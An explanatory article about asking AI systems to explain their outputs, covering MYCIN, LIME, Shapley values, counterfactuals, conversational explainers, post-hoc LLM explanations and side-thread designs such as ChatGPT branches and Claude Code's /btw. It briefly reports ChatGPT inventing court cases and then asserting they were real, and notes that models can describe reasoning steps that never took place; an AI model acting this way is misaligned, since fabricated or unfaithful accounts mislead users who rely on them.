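# Asking an AI to Explain Its Analysis: Explanations, Side Conversations and Their Effect on Trust

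## What it means to ask an AI about its analysis

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now label, summarise and interpret text for people who do not have time to read all of it. A user who doubts or does not understand a result can ask the model about it, often in a side thread, which is a separate conversation attached to that result. The value of the model's prose reply depends on what the user wanted to know and how the system produced the reply, and neither is obvious from reading it.

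The following invented example is used throughout. An employer collects 400 comments from staff, and a language model sorts them into themes. Comment 212 reads, "The new rota is fine, I suppose, if you never see your children." The model labels it "satisfied with scheduling". A manager reviewing the results selects the label and types "why?"

### Four questions in one word

The manager may be asking what the label means, for example whether "satisfied with scheduling" covers only people who like their shifts or also people who put up with them. A good answer defines the category and its limits. It can do this without discussing comment 212, and the manager would then know how to use the label but not whether the comment belongs under it.

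The manager may instead want reasons to think the label is right or wrong. The writer does call the rota "fine", but "I suppose" and the clause about the children turn the compliment into a complaint, and most readers would conclude that the label is wrong. A colleague who has never seen the software could give this answer, and even an excellent reason may have played no part in what the model did.

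Asking for the cause of a label means asking what in the comment, the instructions or the model produced this label rather than another. Suppose the manager's list of themes had an entry for satisfaction with scheduling but none for dissatisfaction. That gap would be a large part of the cause, and the manager would very much want to know about it, since it will have spoiled other labels too. But it would not be a reason to think that the writer is satisfied. Conversely, the writer's description of the rota as "fine" is a reason to think so, but it did not cause the label if the model would have produced the same one with "fine" deleted.

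Last, the manager may want to see the evidence, meaning which words in which comment the output came from, and through which steps. The record of this is called the output's provenance. A reply that quotes "The new rota is fine" from comment 212 gives a correct location that anyone can check, but it fails as a reason because it leaves out the rest of the sentence after the comma. However, if a spreadsheet error had shifted every label down a row, only asking for the evidence would reveal it.

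Hempel separated some of these readings in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), which distinguishes why-questions that seek an explanation from those that seek grounds for belief. Someone who asks why a spacecraft's television apparatus failed accepts that it failed and wants to know the cause. Someone who hears that a hurricane will veer out to sea and asks "why should this be so?" has not yet accepted the claim and wants evidence for it. Hempel added, correctly, that an adequate explanation of a fact must also supply potential grounds for believing that fact. This point is easy to misapply to comment 212, which involves two separate facts, that the model produced the label and that the employee is satisfied. A complete causal account of why the model produced the label would give grounds for believing the first, which the manager already knew, but not the second.

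The same gap appears when people explain themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Lower child obesity may justify the tax, while ministers vote for it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. If a spokesman were asked why the government taxed the drinks and cited the obesity figures, he could be right about the merits of the tax without mentioning why the ministers voted for it.

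### From MYCIN's records to generated prose

Engineers ran into the ambiguity of "why" early. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) to advise physicians on infections. Each of its if-then rules had a number for the strength of the evidence. Under one rule, for example, an organism that was gram-negative and round was *Neisseria* with a certainty of 0.8. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that could achieve it and then to the facts those rules needed. When it lacked a fact, it printed a question for the physician.

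The explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the MYCIN group's own history, Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed, in the programming language Lisp, the rule under consideration. The group saw that a physician could use the same display if it were in English, and wrote a translator. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added a HOW command.

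*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session in which a physician uses MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program first restates the query in full, because WHY alone could be interpreted in several ways. It then prints its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, and the rule that connects this goal to the question. Three conditions of the rule already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection was not acquired in hospital, MYCIN will conclude with certainty 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moves up the chain of reasoning to the next goal, while HOW moves down it to the source of a fact. When the physician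 asks how MYCIN established that the organism was gram-negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

All of this came from a stored structure that the group called the history tree. During the consultation, the program logged each goal, each rule it tried for that goal, whether the rule succeeded and, if it failed, why. A physician could therefore even ask why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, and learn that the one relevant rule required a round organism and that this organism was known not to be round, so the program had never tried the rule. It would be hard to ask for better answers to the cause question and the evidence question, because these answers came from a record of what the program had done.

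MYCIN's WHY command showed which rule needed a fact and what that rule concluded, but not why the rule was sound. Clancey describes discovering this problem in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule barred tetracycline for patients under eight. MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule, but it didn't contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Other answers were accurate but uninformative, because the order in which MYCIN considered rival hypotheses often depended only on the order in which someone had typed in the rules.

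Later systems took away the rules themselves. A classifier that learns from examples holds its knowledge as numerical weights, often far too many to read, so there is no rule to print. Researchers turned to explaining such opaque models from outside, and by 2016 a common approach was to train a simpler, readable model on the opaque model's predictions. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier. Applied to comment 212, LIME would delete words at random to make thousands of variants, run the classifier on every one, and fit a simple model to the results, counting the variants closest to the original most heavily. Formally, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

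L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the classifier, π measures closeness to the original text, L is the error *g* makes in imitating *f* nearby, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The user sees a handful of words with weights, perhaps "fine" pushing strongly towards "satisfied".

Such a list can reveal that a model relies on irrelevant cues. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy was 57.3% on web pages collected separately. They also deliberately built a bad image classifier, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted it at first, but only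 three did after seeing the explanations. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The group was small, and all of them had studied machine learning, which a manager reading staff comments probably has not.

A LIME explanation is an estimate rather than a record in MYCIN's sense, and the simple model can fit badly. But LIME produces the estimate by running the actual classifier repeatedly and measuring what changes the result, so the explanation is still based on the classifier's behaviour. Users wanted more than weighted words. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an update on a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, Gunning (2017) listed questions they would ask a system. The first was "Why did you do that?", and later ones included "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?"

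Language models seem to answer such questions easily. A language model is a program that computes, from the text so far, how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model produced the label on comment 212 this way. When the manager types "why?", the software gives the model a text that normally includes the comment, the label and the new question. The model continues that text by the same procedure, and might write "The writer describes the new rota as fine, which indicates acceptance of the schedule." This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output written after the output itself.

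Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, writes that producing the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model". The second run does not look up a log of the first, as MYCIN did, or experiment on the model, as LIME does. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the output it appears to explain. The paper recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT an evidence question, whether the cases were real. Instead of searching for the cases, it generated new text saying that they were real and that legal databases held them.

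Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. Users often see only a summary of it. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) treats explaining first and answering first as separate procedures. The distinction matters because a model that writes its reasoning first produces the answer from text that includes that reasoning, so the reasoning can shape the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced it. But a reasoning trace is still generated text, and only experiments can establish whether it or a post-hoc explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what caused the output.

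One reply to Sarkar, from *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), is that the complaint holds language models to a standard that people do not meet either. People also explain their decisions by telling a story about the subject matter, with no view of the neurons involved. This seems right as a defence of explanations that answer the reasons question. Sarkar grants much of it, accepting that someone who asked a model for a spreadsheet formula gets more from an account of what the formula does than from an account of the network. The manager can likewise check "the writer calls the rota fine" against the comment, however the model produced that explanation. But the reply concedes the point on the cause question, because it only puts people in the same position as the model. Sarkar's argument assumes that information about the first run is unavailable to the second, an assumption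 researchers are still testing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence that models have such access as mixed, while Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, judge it insufficient to show that models monitor their own states.

A language model will respond to all four readings of "why?", in any wording, whereas MYCIN could handle only the questions its designers had foreseen and could not explain why a rule was right. But a language model can also describe a step that never took place, in the same tone as one that did. MYCIN, barring a bug, could not report using a rule that it had never tried. The software around a language model can recover some of this reliability by keeping records of the exact comment, the prompt and the list of themes, even if the model keeps none. Sarkar counts citations that a user can follow to a web source as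 true explanations because they rely on a mechanism separate from the model.

### Understanding, trust, reliance and error detection

The aims of an explanation can conflict. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, lists several functions of a good explanation, including exposing faults in a program's reasoning during development and persuading users that unexpected advice is appropriate. Persuasion helps a physician who receives sound but surprising advice, but it would mislead the manager looking at comment 212, because that comment's label is wrong. Four terms help distinguish these effects.

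A user understands the system if they know how it arrives at its outputs well enough to predict what it would do with a different comment. Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or rejecting the system's answer. Error detection is noticing that a particular output is wrong.

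In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how experiments measure trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that the two can differ, since a person may have to depend on a system they think little of. They call reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference, and they call accepting incorrect advice overreliance. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See observed that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. A manager with one afternoon to get through 400 comments is in roughly that position, and may keep the label on comment 212, despite not trusting it much, because 188 more are waiting.

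## The questions people ask and how explanation systems answer them

If the manager does stop at comment 212, they can ask more than "why?". In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a widely cited list of what users want to know, the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank. They first listed the questions that each explanation technique of the time could answer. They then showed the list to 20 designers of AI products at IBM and added questions that the designers had heard from users. Three of the list's nine categories cover what data the model learned from, what its output is for and how well it performs. The other six concern the model's behaviour, and the table below applies each of them to comment 212. The answers in the right-hand column follow a guide to matching questions with techniques that Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) published in *Question-Driven Design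 Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*.

| Type | Asked about comment 212 | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model decide which theme a comment belongs to? | The features or rules that matter most across all comments |
| Why | Why did the model choose "satisfied with scheduling"? | The words that pushed it towards the label, or similar comments with the same label |
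| Why not | Why didn't it choose "dissatisfied with scheduling"? | What the comment contains or lacks that kept it out of that theme |
| What if | What would the label be without "I suppose"? | The model's label for the edited comment |
| How to be that | What small change would turn the label into "dissatisfied"? | An edit that changes the label |
| How to still be this | How much could the comment change and still count as "satisfied"? | The edits that leave the label as it is |

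The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" questions highest, and these came up for every product, usually after a surprising result. The designers could recall only three "what if" or "how to be" questions from users. But few commercial products offered explanations of that kind, so users may not have known they could ask.

Some of the questions that designers reported, including "what do you mean by...?", did not fit any of the bank's nine categories. The manager needs to ask that question if the meaning of the label is unclear. The researchers also collected the questions second-hand, from designers at a single company. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tried the bank with people using an AI system and repeatedly found needs that it did not cover.

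### Why this label and not that one

When people ask why something happened, they usually don't mention the alternative they have in mind. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. He concluded that people ask why something happened instead of something else, usually something they had expected. He calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton.

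Which answers are useful depends on the foil. "The comment is about the rota" is a reasonable reply to a manager who expected comment 212 to appear under "family life". It is useless to a manager who expected "dissatisfied with scheduling", because a complaint under that theme could also be about the rota. That manager needs to know how the model handled "I suppose" and the clause about children, or that the list of themes had no entry for dissatisfaction. Miller's paper has a similar case in an imagined dialogue with a program that identifies spiders and insects. The user asks why the program did not label an eight-legged animal an octopus, and it replies that it only classifies arthropods.

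Miller also argues that people want one or two causes, selected from a very large number. A complete causal account of the label on comment 212 would include the model's training data and every word of its instructions, which is more than a person with 400 comments to get through wants. A foil makes the selection easier, since the explainer need only mention what separates the two cases. For example, an explainer who is asked why a picture shows a beetle rather than a spider need only point out that the animal has six legs.

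Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think not every "why" question has a foil, because some people are curious about how a fact came about and have no alternative in mind. A manager who wants to know how the labelling works in general might be one of them, but someone reacting to one odd label probably has a different label in mind. A harder, practical problem is that people seldom say what they expected, so a system has to guess or ask. Choosing which causes to mention also gives the explainer some room to mislead. Miller notes that if the aim is to win trust, a less likely cause that convinces the listener may serve better than the true one.

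Designers in Liao and colleagues' study had already encountered the problem of the missing foil, because their tools could often answer "why" but not "why not". One designer of a text product said that highlighting the keywords behind a prediction did nothing to explain an error. Another had used LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, in a tool for managing sales stock. LIME could show that a pair of trousers would not sell because it was boot cut, but the designer wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

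### Two explanations a computer can calculate

Explanation systems usually answer "why" with feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. In a table of patients, these parts, or features, are columns such as age and blood glucose. In a comment, they might be words or phrases. One standard way to divide the responsibility is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for splitting a team's winnings fairly among the players.

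Take two features of comment 212, the word "fine" and the clause "if you never see your children". Suppose someone removes one or both, runs the model on each version and records the probability it gives to "satisfied with scheduling". The numbers here are invented.

| Features left in the comment | Probability of "satisfied" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| "fine" only | 0.90 |
| The clause only | 0.20 |
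| Both | 0.70 |

The effect of "fine" depends on what is already there. Added first, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, a gain of 0.40. Added after the clause, it raises it from 0.20 to 0.70, a gain of 0.50. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, +0.45. The clause lowers the probability by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.20 if it comes second, so its value is −0.25. Together the values make +0.20, exactly the difference between the full comment (0.70) and the version with neither feature (0.50). With *n* features, the same averaging over every possible order gives

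φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the value of feature *i*, *v* is the model's score, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

These values would show the manager that the model counted the clause against satisfaction but gave more weight to "fine". They would not show what the model would do if another word replaced "fine". Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) explain in *Explanation Navigator* that knowing a feature counted against a result does not establish how the result would change if the feature changed, although several people they interviewed assumed that it did.

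A counterfactual explanation answers that question by naming a change to the input that would have produced a different output. Suppose the manager's list does include "dissatisfied with scheduling", and replacing only the word "fine" with "bearable" changes the model's label to "dissatisfied". The explanation is then "if the writer had said 'bearable' instead of 'fine', the label would have been 'dissatisfied'". This comes close to what Miller describes, and *Semantics and explanation* (2020) calls the counterfactual explanation contrastive for that reason. But *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns against treating the two as the same. A counterfactual gives a small edit that changes the result, while a contrastive explanation sets out the difference between two particular results. The distinction is less clear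 when there are only two possible labels, but with twenty themes, an edit that moves comment 212 into "workload" does not tell the manager why it was not under "family life".

### From a typed question to a computed reply

Most users don't know that these calculations exist, so they can't choose which ones to run. A conversational explainer takes a question in ordinary language and chooses for them. The best-known example is TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. It works with classifiers that make predictions from tables of data, such as one that predicts diabetes from patients' measurements.

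If a nurse asks how important body mass index (BMI) is for the predictions on patients over 30, a language model first translates the question into a short command in a formal language. The command filters the table to ages above 30, then ranks the importance of BMI. The software blocks any output that breaks this language's grammar, so the system can run every command the model produces. If the nurse then asks, "and for these people, what matters more?", another command retrieves the earlier filter.

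TalkToModel then runs LIME at several settings, along with a method that estimates Shapley values, and tests each by making small random changes to the features it ranked highest. Changing the features that matter most should change the prediction a lot, so the system keeps the method whose top features change it most. It then inserts the results into prewritten sentences. The nurse reads that, for data with age greater than 30, BMI has an average rank of 2.86 out of eight features.

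Slack and colleagues found that their command language could express 30 of the 31 questions they took from the question bank. Translating real wording into commands was harder. On three test sets, their best language model produced exactly the right command for 64% to 77% of questions, but for only 24% to 51% of those that combined commands in ways missing from its training examples. In a user study, 45 healthcare workers correctly answered 92% of the questions they completed with TalkToModel and 66% of those they completed with a point-and-click dashboard. Median time per question across all participants was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. The software could look up the answers to these questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a given patient. The experiment showed that conversation makes explanations easier to find, but it did not test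 whether people could tell when the diabetes model was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues built a newer explainer for a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. A language model picks from a fixed set of explanation tools, ordinary code runs the chosen tool on the scoring model, and the language model puts the result into words. Before a tool is chosen, the system checks the question against written notes on what each kind of explanation can and cannot show. If an applicant looking at feature attributions asks what to change to get a better score, the system first explains why the attributions cannot show this, then gives an explanation that can.

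Both designs calculate the answer outside the language model, which makes invented answers less likely. If a user asks how much one feature mattered, the figure comes from running the model being explained. The language model can still misread the question, in which case the user gets a correct answer to a different question. TalkToModel makes this easier to spot by stating in its reply which data it used, much as MYCIN restated the physician's WHY in full. Its fixed sentences also prevent wording mistakes, which are possible in Xuan and colleagues' system, but that system's replies are more natural.

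The separation also fails if the system skips the calculation. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) built a similar planning assistant and checked by hand how it had translated 100 questions. It had interpreted 91 correctly. In some of the other cases, it passed the question to the language model that words the replies when it should have run a new calculation.

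### What changes when the input is free text

The manager's labels come from a language model reading prose. Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2024) adapted the TalkToModel approach to this situation in *LLMCheckup*. A single language model translates the user's question, does the original task and supplies some of the explanations. They demonstrated it on fact checking and common-sense questions. The largest model they tried translated 88% of 119 test questions correctly when it first chose an operation and then filled in the details. They did not run a user study.

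LLMCheckup's menu offers two kinds of answer, both shown in the same chat window. A request for feature attribution runs a calculation on the model, as in TalkToModel. A request for a rationale prompts the language model to write one, a post-hoc explanation like the reply the manager got by typing "why?". For counterfactuals, the system also prompts the language model, asking it to write an altered input that would change the answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such self-written counterfactuals in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. The models' edits usually did change their prediction, but were much larger than necessary and so revealed little about what the prediction depended on. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models typically changed too little and the prediction stayed the same.

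This is easy to check. If the model's explanation is that "bearable" would have changed the label, the manager can make that edit and submit the comment again. "What if" questions transfer from tables to text better than any other kind because anyone who can edit a sentence can test the answer.

Attribution carries over less well, even when the output is one label from a fixed list. The calculation for comment 212 required choosing features and a way to remove them. In a table, the columns are already separate features, and a program can replace a patient's glucose reading with a typical value. Removing "fine" from comment 212 leaves "The new rota is, I suppose, if you never see your children", which no employee would write, and the model may be reacting to the broken grammar. Treating each of the comment's 13 words as a feature would also require running 8,192 versions, compared with four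 for the two features above. Grouping words into phrases reduces that number but gives a coarser answer.

*llmSHAP* (2025) identifies another obstacle. Shapley values assume that the same input always gives the same output, but developers usually set language models to choose their words partly at random, so the mathematical guarantees no longer hold. The method can still be useful where the output is a score. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applied a version of it to language models' predictions about financial text and found that the results had several properties finance experts would expect, though it too lists the amount of computing required as a limitation.

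Summaries and interpretations are harder still to explain, because there is no single probability to divide up. According to *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), existing attribution methods suit closed tasks such as classification, and Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended writing. If the manager's model had written "staff are broadly content with the new rota", a user could still delete comment 212 and see whether the sentence changed, but someone would have to decide how much the wording must change to count as a different summary.

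### Helping people find a question

All of this assumes that the user has a question to type. When Liao, Pribić and colleagues asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know from a system predicting patients' risk, one person came up with twelve questions and another with only three. Experience with AI affected both the number and the range of their questions. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues of their own planning assistant, lay users often struggled to formulate questions. They used the explanations less than the researchers had intended and kept to a narrow range of questions.

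Some people are unsure what they are allowed to ask. In *Can AI explain AI?* (2024), Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues recorded people trying to understand a simulation in which cats learn to dodge falling hotdogs. A GPT-4 chatbot beside the simulation was there to explain it. One woman wondered aloud whether the AI was playing for the hotdogs or the cats. Her husband typed "who do you want to be the winner?", and she objected that this was not a "correct question". The chatbot replied that it had no preferences and that the aim was to watch the cats improve. The couple concluded that the AI played for the cats.

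Fouilhé and colleagues responded to their pilot by adding suggested questions. Each time the user produced a new plan, a language model used the plan and the goals it left out to generate one to three questions, which appeared as buttons. In the main study, participants planned a family's afternoon with more activities than there was time for. The 66 people who had suggested questions took 62% of their questions from the buttons and typed the rest. The buttons often suggested asking whether any more goals would fit without giving up the current ones, which helped make "can I...?" by far the most common type of question. This group's plans were not clearly better than those of 65 people who chose from a fixed menu of questions and got template answers. The groups averaged 20.8 and 20.5 points, respectively, out of a possible 27.

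For comment 212, a useful button might offer the question "Is there a theme for complaints about scheduling?", which the manager may never think to ask. LLMCheckup's suggestions are more mechanical, in that after showing which words mattered, it proposes another operation from the same category, such as a written rationale. This keeps the conversation going, but the new explanation may be weaker evidence than the one the user already has.

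Chatbots now also ask their users questions. Before labelling anything, the model might ask the manager whether grudging acceptance should count as satisfaction. This clarifying question establishes what the user wants and doesn't explain an output, since there is none yet. A clarifying question can also help the system give an explanation. If the manager types "why?" and the system asks "rather than which label?", the manager's reply supplies the foil, the alternative label that the explanation should address.

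Answering clarifying questions can make people check less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, and deliberately made two of every three recommendations violate the stated requirements. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. This group spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39%. They reported no more trust in the assistant than the others did. They were also more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked them about.

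## How side conversations attached to an output work

If the manager asks about comment 212 in the main conversation, the question and reply become part of the text the model reads before writing anything else, such as a summary of all 400 comments. A long discussion of one sarcastic employee could distract the model, and it pushes the results further up the screen. A side thread keeps that discussion out of the main conversation.

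People made their own side threads before products offered them. For *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) spoke to eight people who used language models heavily at work. Seven had struggled to explore an alternative without losing or cluttering their existing conversation. One habitually kept 15 to 20 ChatGPT tabs open, and another typed "BRANCH:" into the chat to mark where a digression began. A third copied single paragraphs into new chats, worked on them there and recombined the results by hand.

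### Five design choices

A designer of side threads has to decide what the user can attach a thread to, what earlier text the model receives, whether the model can look things up, whether the thread is kept, and whether its conclusions go back to the main conversation.

A thread's anchor is the passage, label or message it is attached to. It can be as small as a word or as large as a web page, as in ChatGPT Side Chat, a browser feature that Caswell reviews in *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade*. An anchor does not always come with a separate thread. Selecting text in ChatGPT shows an "Ask ChatGPT" option, but a forum reply in *Inline Floating Quick-Answer Panel for Selected Text* (2026) explains that this only quotes the selection in the usual message box. The answer appears at the bottom of the same chat. Sometimes the software sets the anchor. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*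 (2026), ChatGPT began highlighting important people, places, products and ideas in its answers in January 2026, and tapping a highlight opens a side panel with key facts and sources.

The inherited context is the earlier text that the model receives along with the question. It might be the anchored passage alone, everything up to the anchor, or the whole conversation, including what came after the anchor. The model can retrieve other information only if it has tools, such as web search or the ability to open a file.

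Some threads disappear when the user closes them, while others stay available so that a colleague can later find out why a label changed. In *In-conversation temporary side threads that do not affect the main chat context*, a ChatGPT user asks for the option to end a thread by discarding it, saving it as a branch, or merging a summary of its conclusion into the main chat. Only merging would affect what the model writes next in the main chat.

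### Two threads on comment 212

Suppose again that the manager's list of themes includes satisfaction with scheduling but not dissatisfaction. The list is near the top of the main conversation, followed by the comments and the model's labels.

In one design, the manager clicks the label and a small box opens. The software sends the model only comment 212, its label and the question "why?". The model has no tools, and the exchange disappears when the box closes. The model might reply that "fine" suggests acceptance but the clause about children makes the comment sound more like a complaint. That helps the manager judge whether the label is right. But the model cannot mention the gap in the list of themes, because the software did not send it the list. The manager closes the box knowing the label is wrong, but it stays wrong in the results, as do the labels on any similar comments.

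In the other design, the thread inherits the whole conversation, stays attached to the label and can send changes back, and the model can search the spreadsheet. The model now has the list of themes and may point out that none of them covered complaints about the rota. It can also search the other comments labelled "satisfied with scheduling" and find, say, nine more that read like complaints. The manager adds the missing theme, the software relabels all ten comments, and a short note of the change appears in the main conversation.

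The second design suits this problem better, but it has drawbacks. If the model has already written that staff are broadly content with the new rota, it will read that sentence before it answers, and its answer may favour the same conclusion. A mistaken correction would also spread to ten labels. The small box is enough for a manager who only wants to know what "rota" means.

### ChatGPT's branches and Claude Code's /btw

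Two widely available products make nearly opposite choices. OpenAI added branching to ChatGPT's website on 4 September 2025 for all logged-in users. Many users had wanted the feature, and BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Useful New Feature No Other Chatbot Can Match* mentions a request on X with more than a million views. The user opens the menu on a message and selects "Branch in new chat". Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025) explained that the new chat contains the whole conversation up to that message, and the original stays as it was. The feature has kept this behaviour. When Mohitupa, in *Branching conversations for long-term learning and projects*, asked on OpenAI's forum for a way to keep side questions out of a long lesson, a reply suggested the same menu item and described it the same way.

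Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can work on a task for a long time without supervision. Since March 2026 at the latest, users have been able to type /btw ("by the way") followed by a question, even while it is working. Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a page of the product's documentation, says that the model receives the entire current conversation when answering but cannot read files, run commands or search. It gives one reply, in a panel that the user dismisses, and neither the question nor the reply enters the conversation history. ice-ice-bear's *Claude Code /btw* (2026), a personal blog post, says that tools are withheld because using them could interfere with the main task.

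Anthropic has since made these answers easier to keep. According to its current list of commands, typing /btw without a question brings back the most recent side question and lets the user browse earlier answers. An update also added a shortcut for copying an answer (Anthropic, 2026).

| Choice | ChatGPT's "Branch in new chat" | Claude Code's /btw |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Any message the user picks | The session as a whole |
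| Inherited context | The conversation up to that message | The entire current conversation |
| Tools | Those of an ordinary chat | None |
| Persistence | A separate chat that the user can continue | One reply, outside the history, which the user can reopen |
| Return to the main conversation | By hand | By hand |

Neither feature lets the manager attach a question to one label. In ChatGPT, the branch would start from the message containing all 400 labels, so the manager would have to name comment 212 in the question. A branch also leaves out later messages. If the manager corrected the list of themes two messages after the labels appeared, a branch from the labels would omit the correction, whereas a /btw question would include it.

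/btw suits a quick question about something already in the conversation, and a branch suits a longer investigation. Some products offer both kinds. OpenClaw, an AI assistant used through messaging apps, has a one-shot /btw modelled on Claude Code's and also a persistent side chat. OpenClaw's *BTW side questions* describes the two as deliberately separate. The side chat is read-only and starts from a limited amount of the main session's visible text. Claude Code has three more commands that copy the conversation. According to Anthropic, /branch moves the user into the copy, /fork runs the copy in the background, and /subtask gives a job to a copy that reports its result to the main conversation.

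### What researchers have measured

Amin and colleagues later built CanvasConvo, which lets users start a branch from any message. The branch copies the conversation up to that point and continues separately. Besides the usual chat, users can open a map of the conversation that shows every message as a node and each branch as a separate area connected to the message it came from. Other researchers have built similar interfaces, including Branchat, which also shows the conversation as a tree alongside the chat.

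Twenty-four people, most of them experienced with language models, used CanvasConvo for five days. They first did a set task that encouraged them to create branches, then used the system for their own work. They created 79 branches and opened branches 93 times. Amin and colleagues point out that these totals don't show that people often returned to branches, because opening a new branch for the first time also counts. The chat accounted for 47% of recorded actions and the map for 28%. Participants gave the system an average usability score of 78.9, above the usual benchmark of 68, and 96% found it easy to revisit earlier parts of a conversation. The study had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot.

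One participant said, "I didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know." This uncertainty can make a branch's explanations hard to interpret. If a reply about comment 212 does not mention the list of themes, the list may have been irrelevant, or the model may never have received it. The manager cannot tell which unless the interface shows what the branch inherited.

In *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025) tested, without human users, whether branching improves the model's answers. They wrote 30 programming scenarios in which a developer describes a problem, asks about three unrelated topics and then returns to the problem with a final question. In the ordinary version, the model received the whole conversation, an average of 31 messages. In the branched version, the three digressions stayed on their own branches, which left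 13 messages.

GPT-4 answered the final question in both versions, and a separate GPT-4 session scored the answers out of ten without being told which version each came from. The average rose from 8.46 without branching to 8.67 with it, or 2.5%. Most of the gain came from two of the five criteria, staying focused (8.70 to 9.10) and using the earlier discussion appropriately (7.37 to 7.87). Accuracy hardly changed, at 9.03 and 9.07, and the difference was not statistically significant. Branching helped in 20 scenarios, made no difference in nine and hurt slightly in one.

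This is modest evidence that keeping irrelevant digressions out of a conversation helps the model stay on topic. One model from early 2024 both wrote and graded the answers, and newer models may be harder to distract. The digressions in the experiment also had nothing to do with the final question, so leaving them out was unlikely to do harm. The manager's discussion of comment 212, however, turned up a fault in the list of themes that the main analysis needs.

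*LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that comes closer to an anchored thread. It displays a research paper with a panel on either side. Readers can highlight a sentence and click to see how an AI agent from another discipline would interpret it. They can also ask for a critical question about a section, write an answer, compare it with an agent's and revise it.

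The researchers assigned 46 students to one agent, several agents or none, and had each read six papers over two weeks. In tests before and after, the students answered set questions about a paper, and four doctoral students graded the answers for critical thinking. Scores rose significantly in both groups with agents, by more than one standard deviation, but did not rise significantly in the group without. That group had also written and revised answers, prompted by a fixed reminder, so practice alone does not explain the difference. But no group used an ordinary chatbot, so the students may have benefited simply from getting AI feedback, whether or not it was attached to the passage. They were also learning to criticise papers written by people, a different skill from noticing that an AI has mislabelled a comment.

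Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, compared ordinary chat with a new interface that put a slider, not a side thread, beside each reply. The slider made the reply's language simpler or more technical. Of 16 people who tried both versions, 13 appreciated the flexibility, and seven typed requests for a different level of difficulty at some point in the study. For a reader who finds an explanation too technical, a slider may be quicker than a side conversation.

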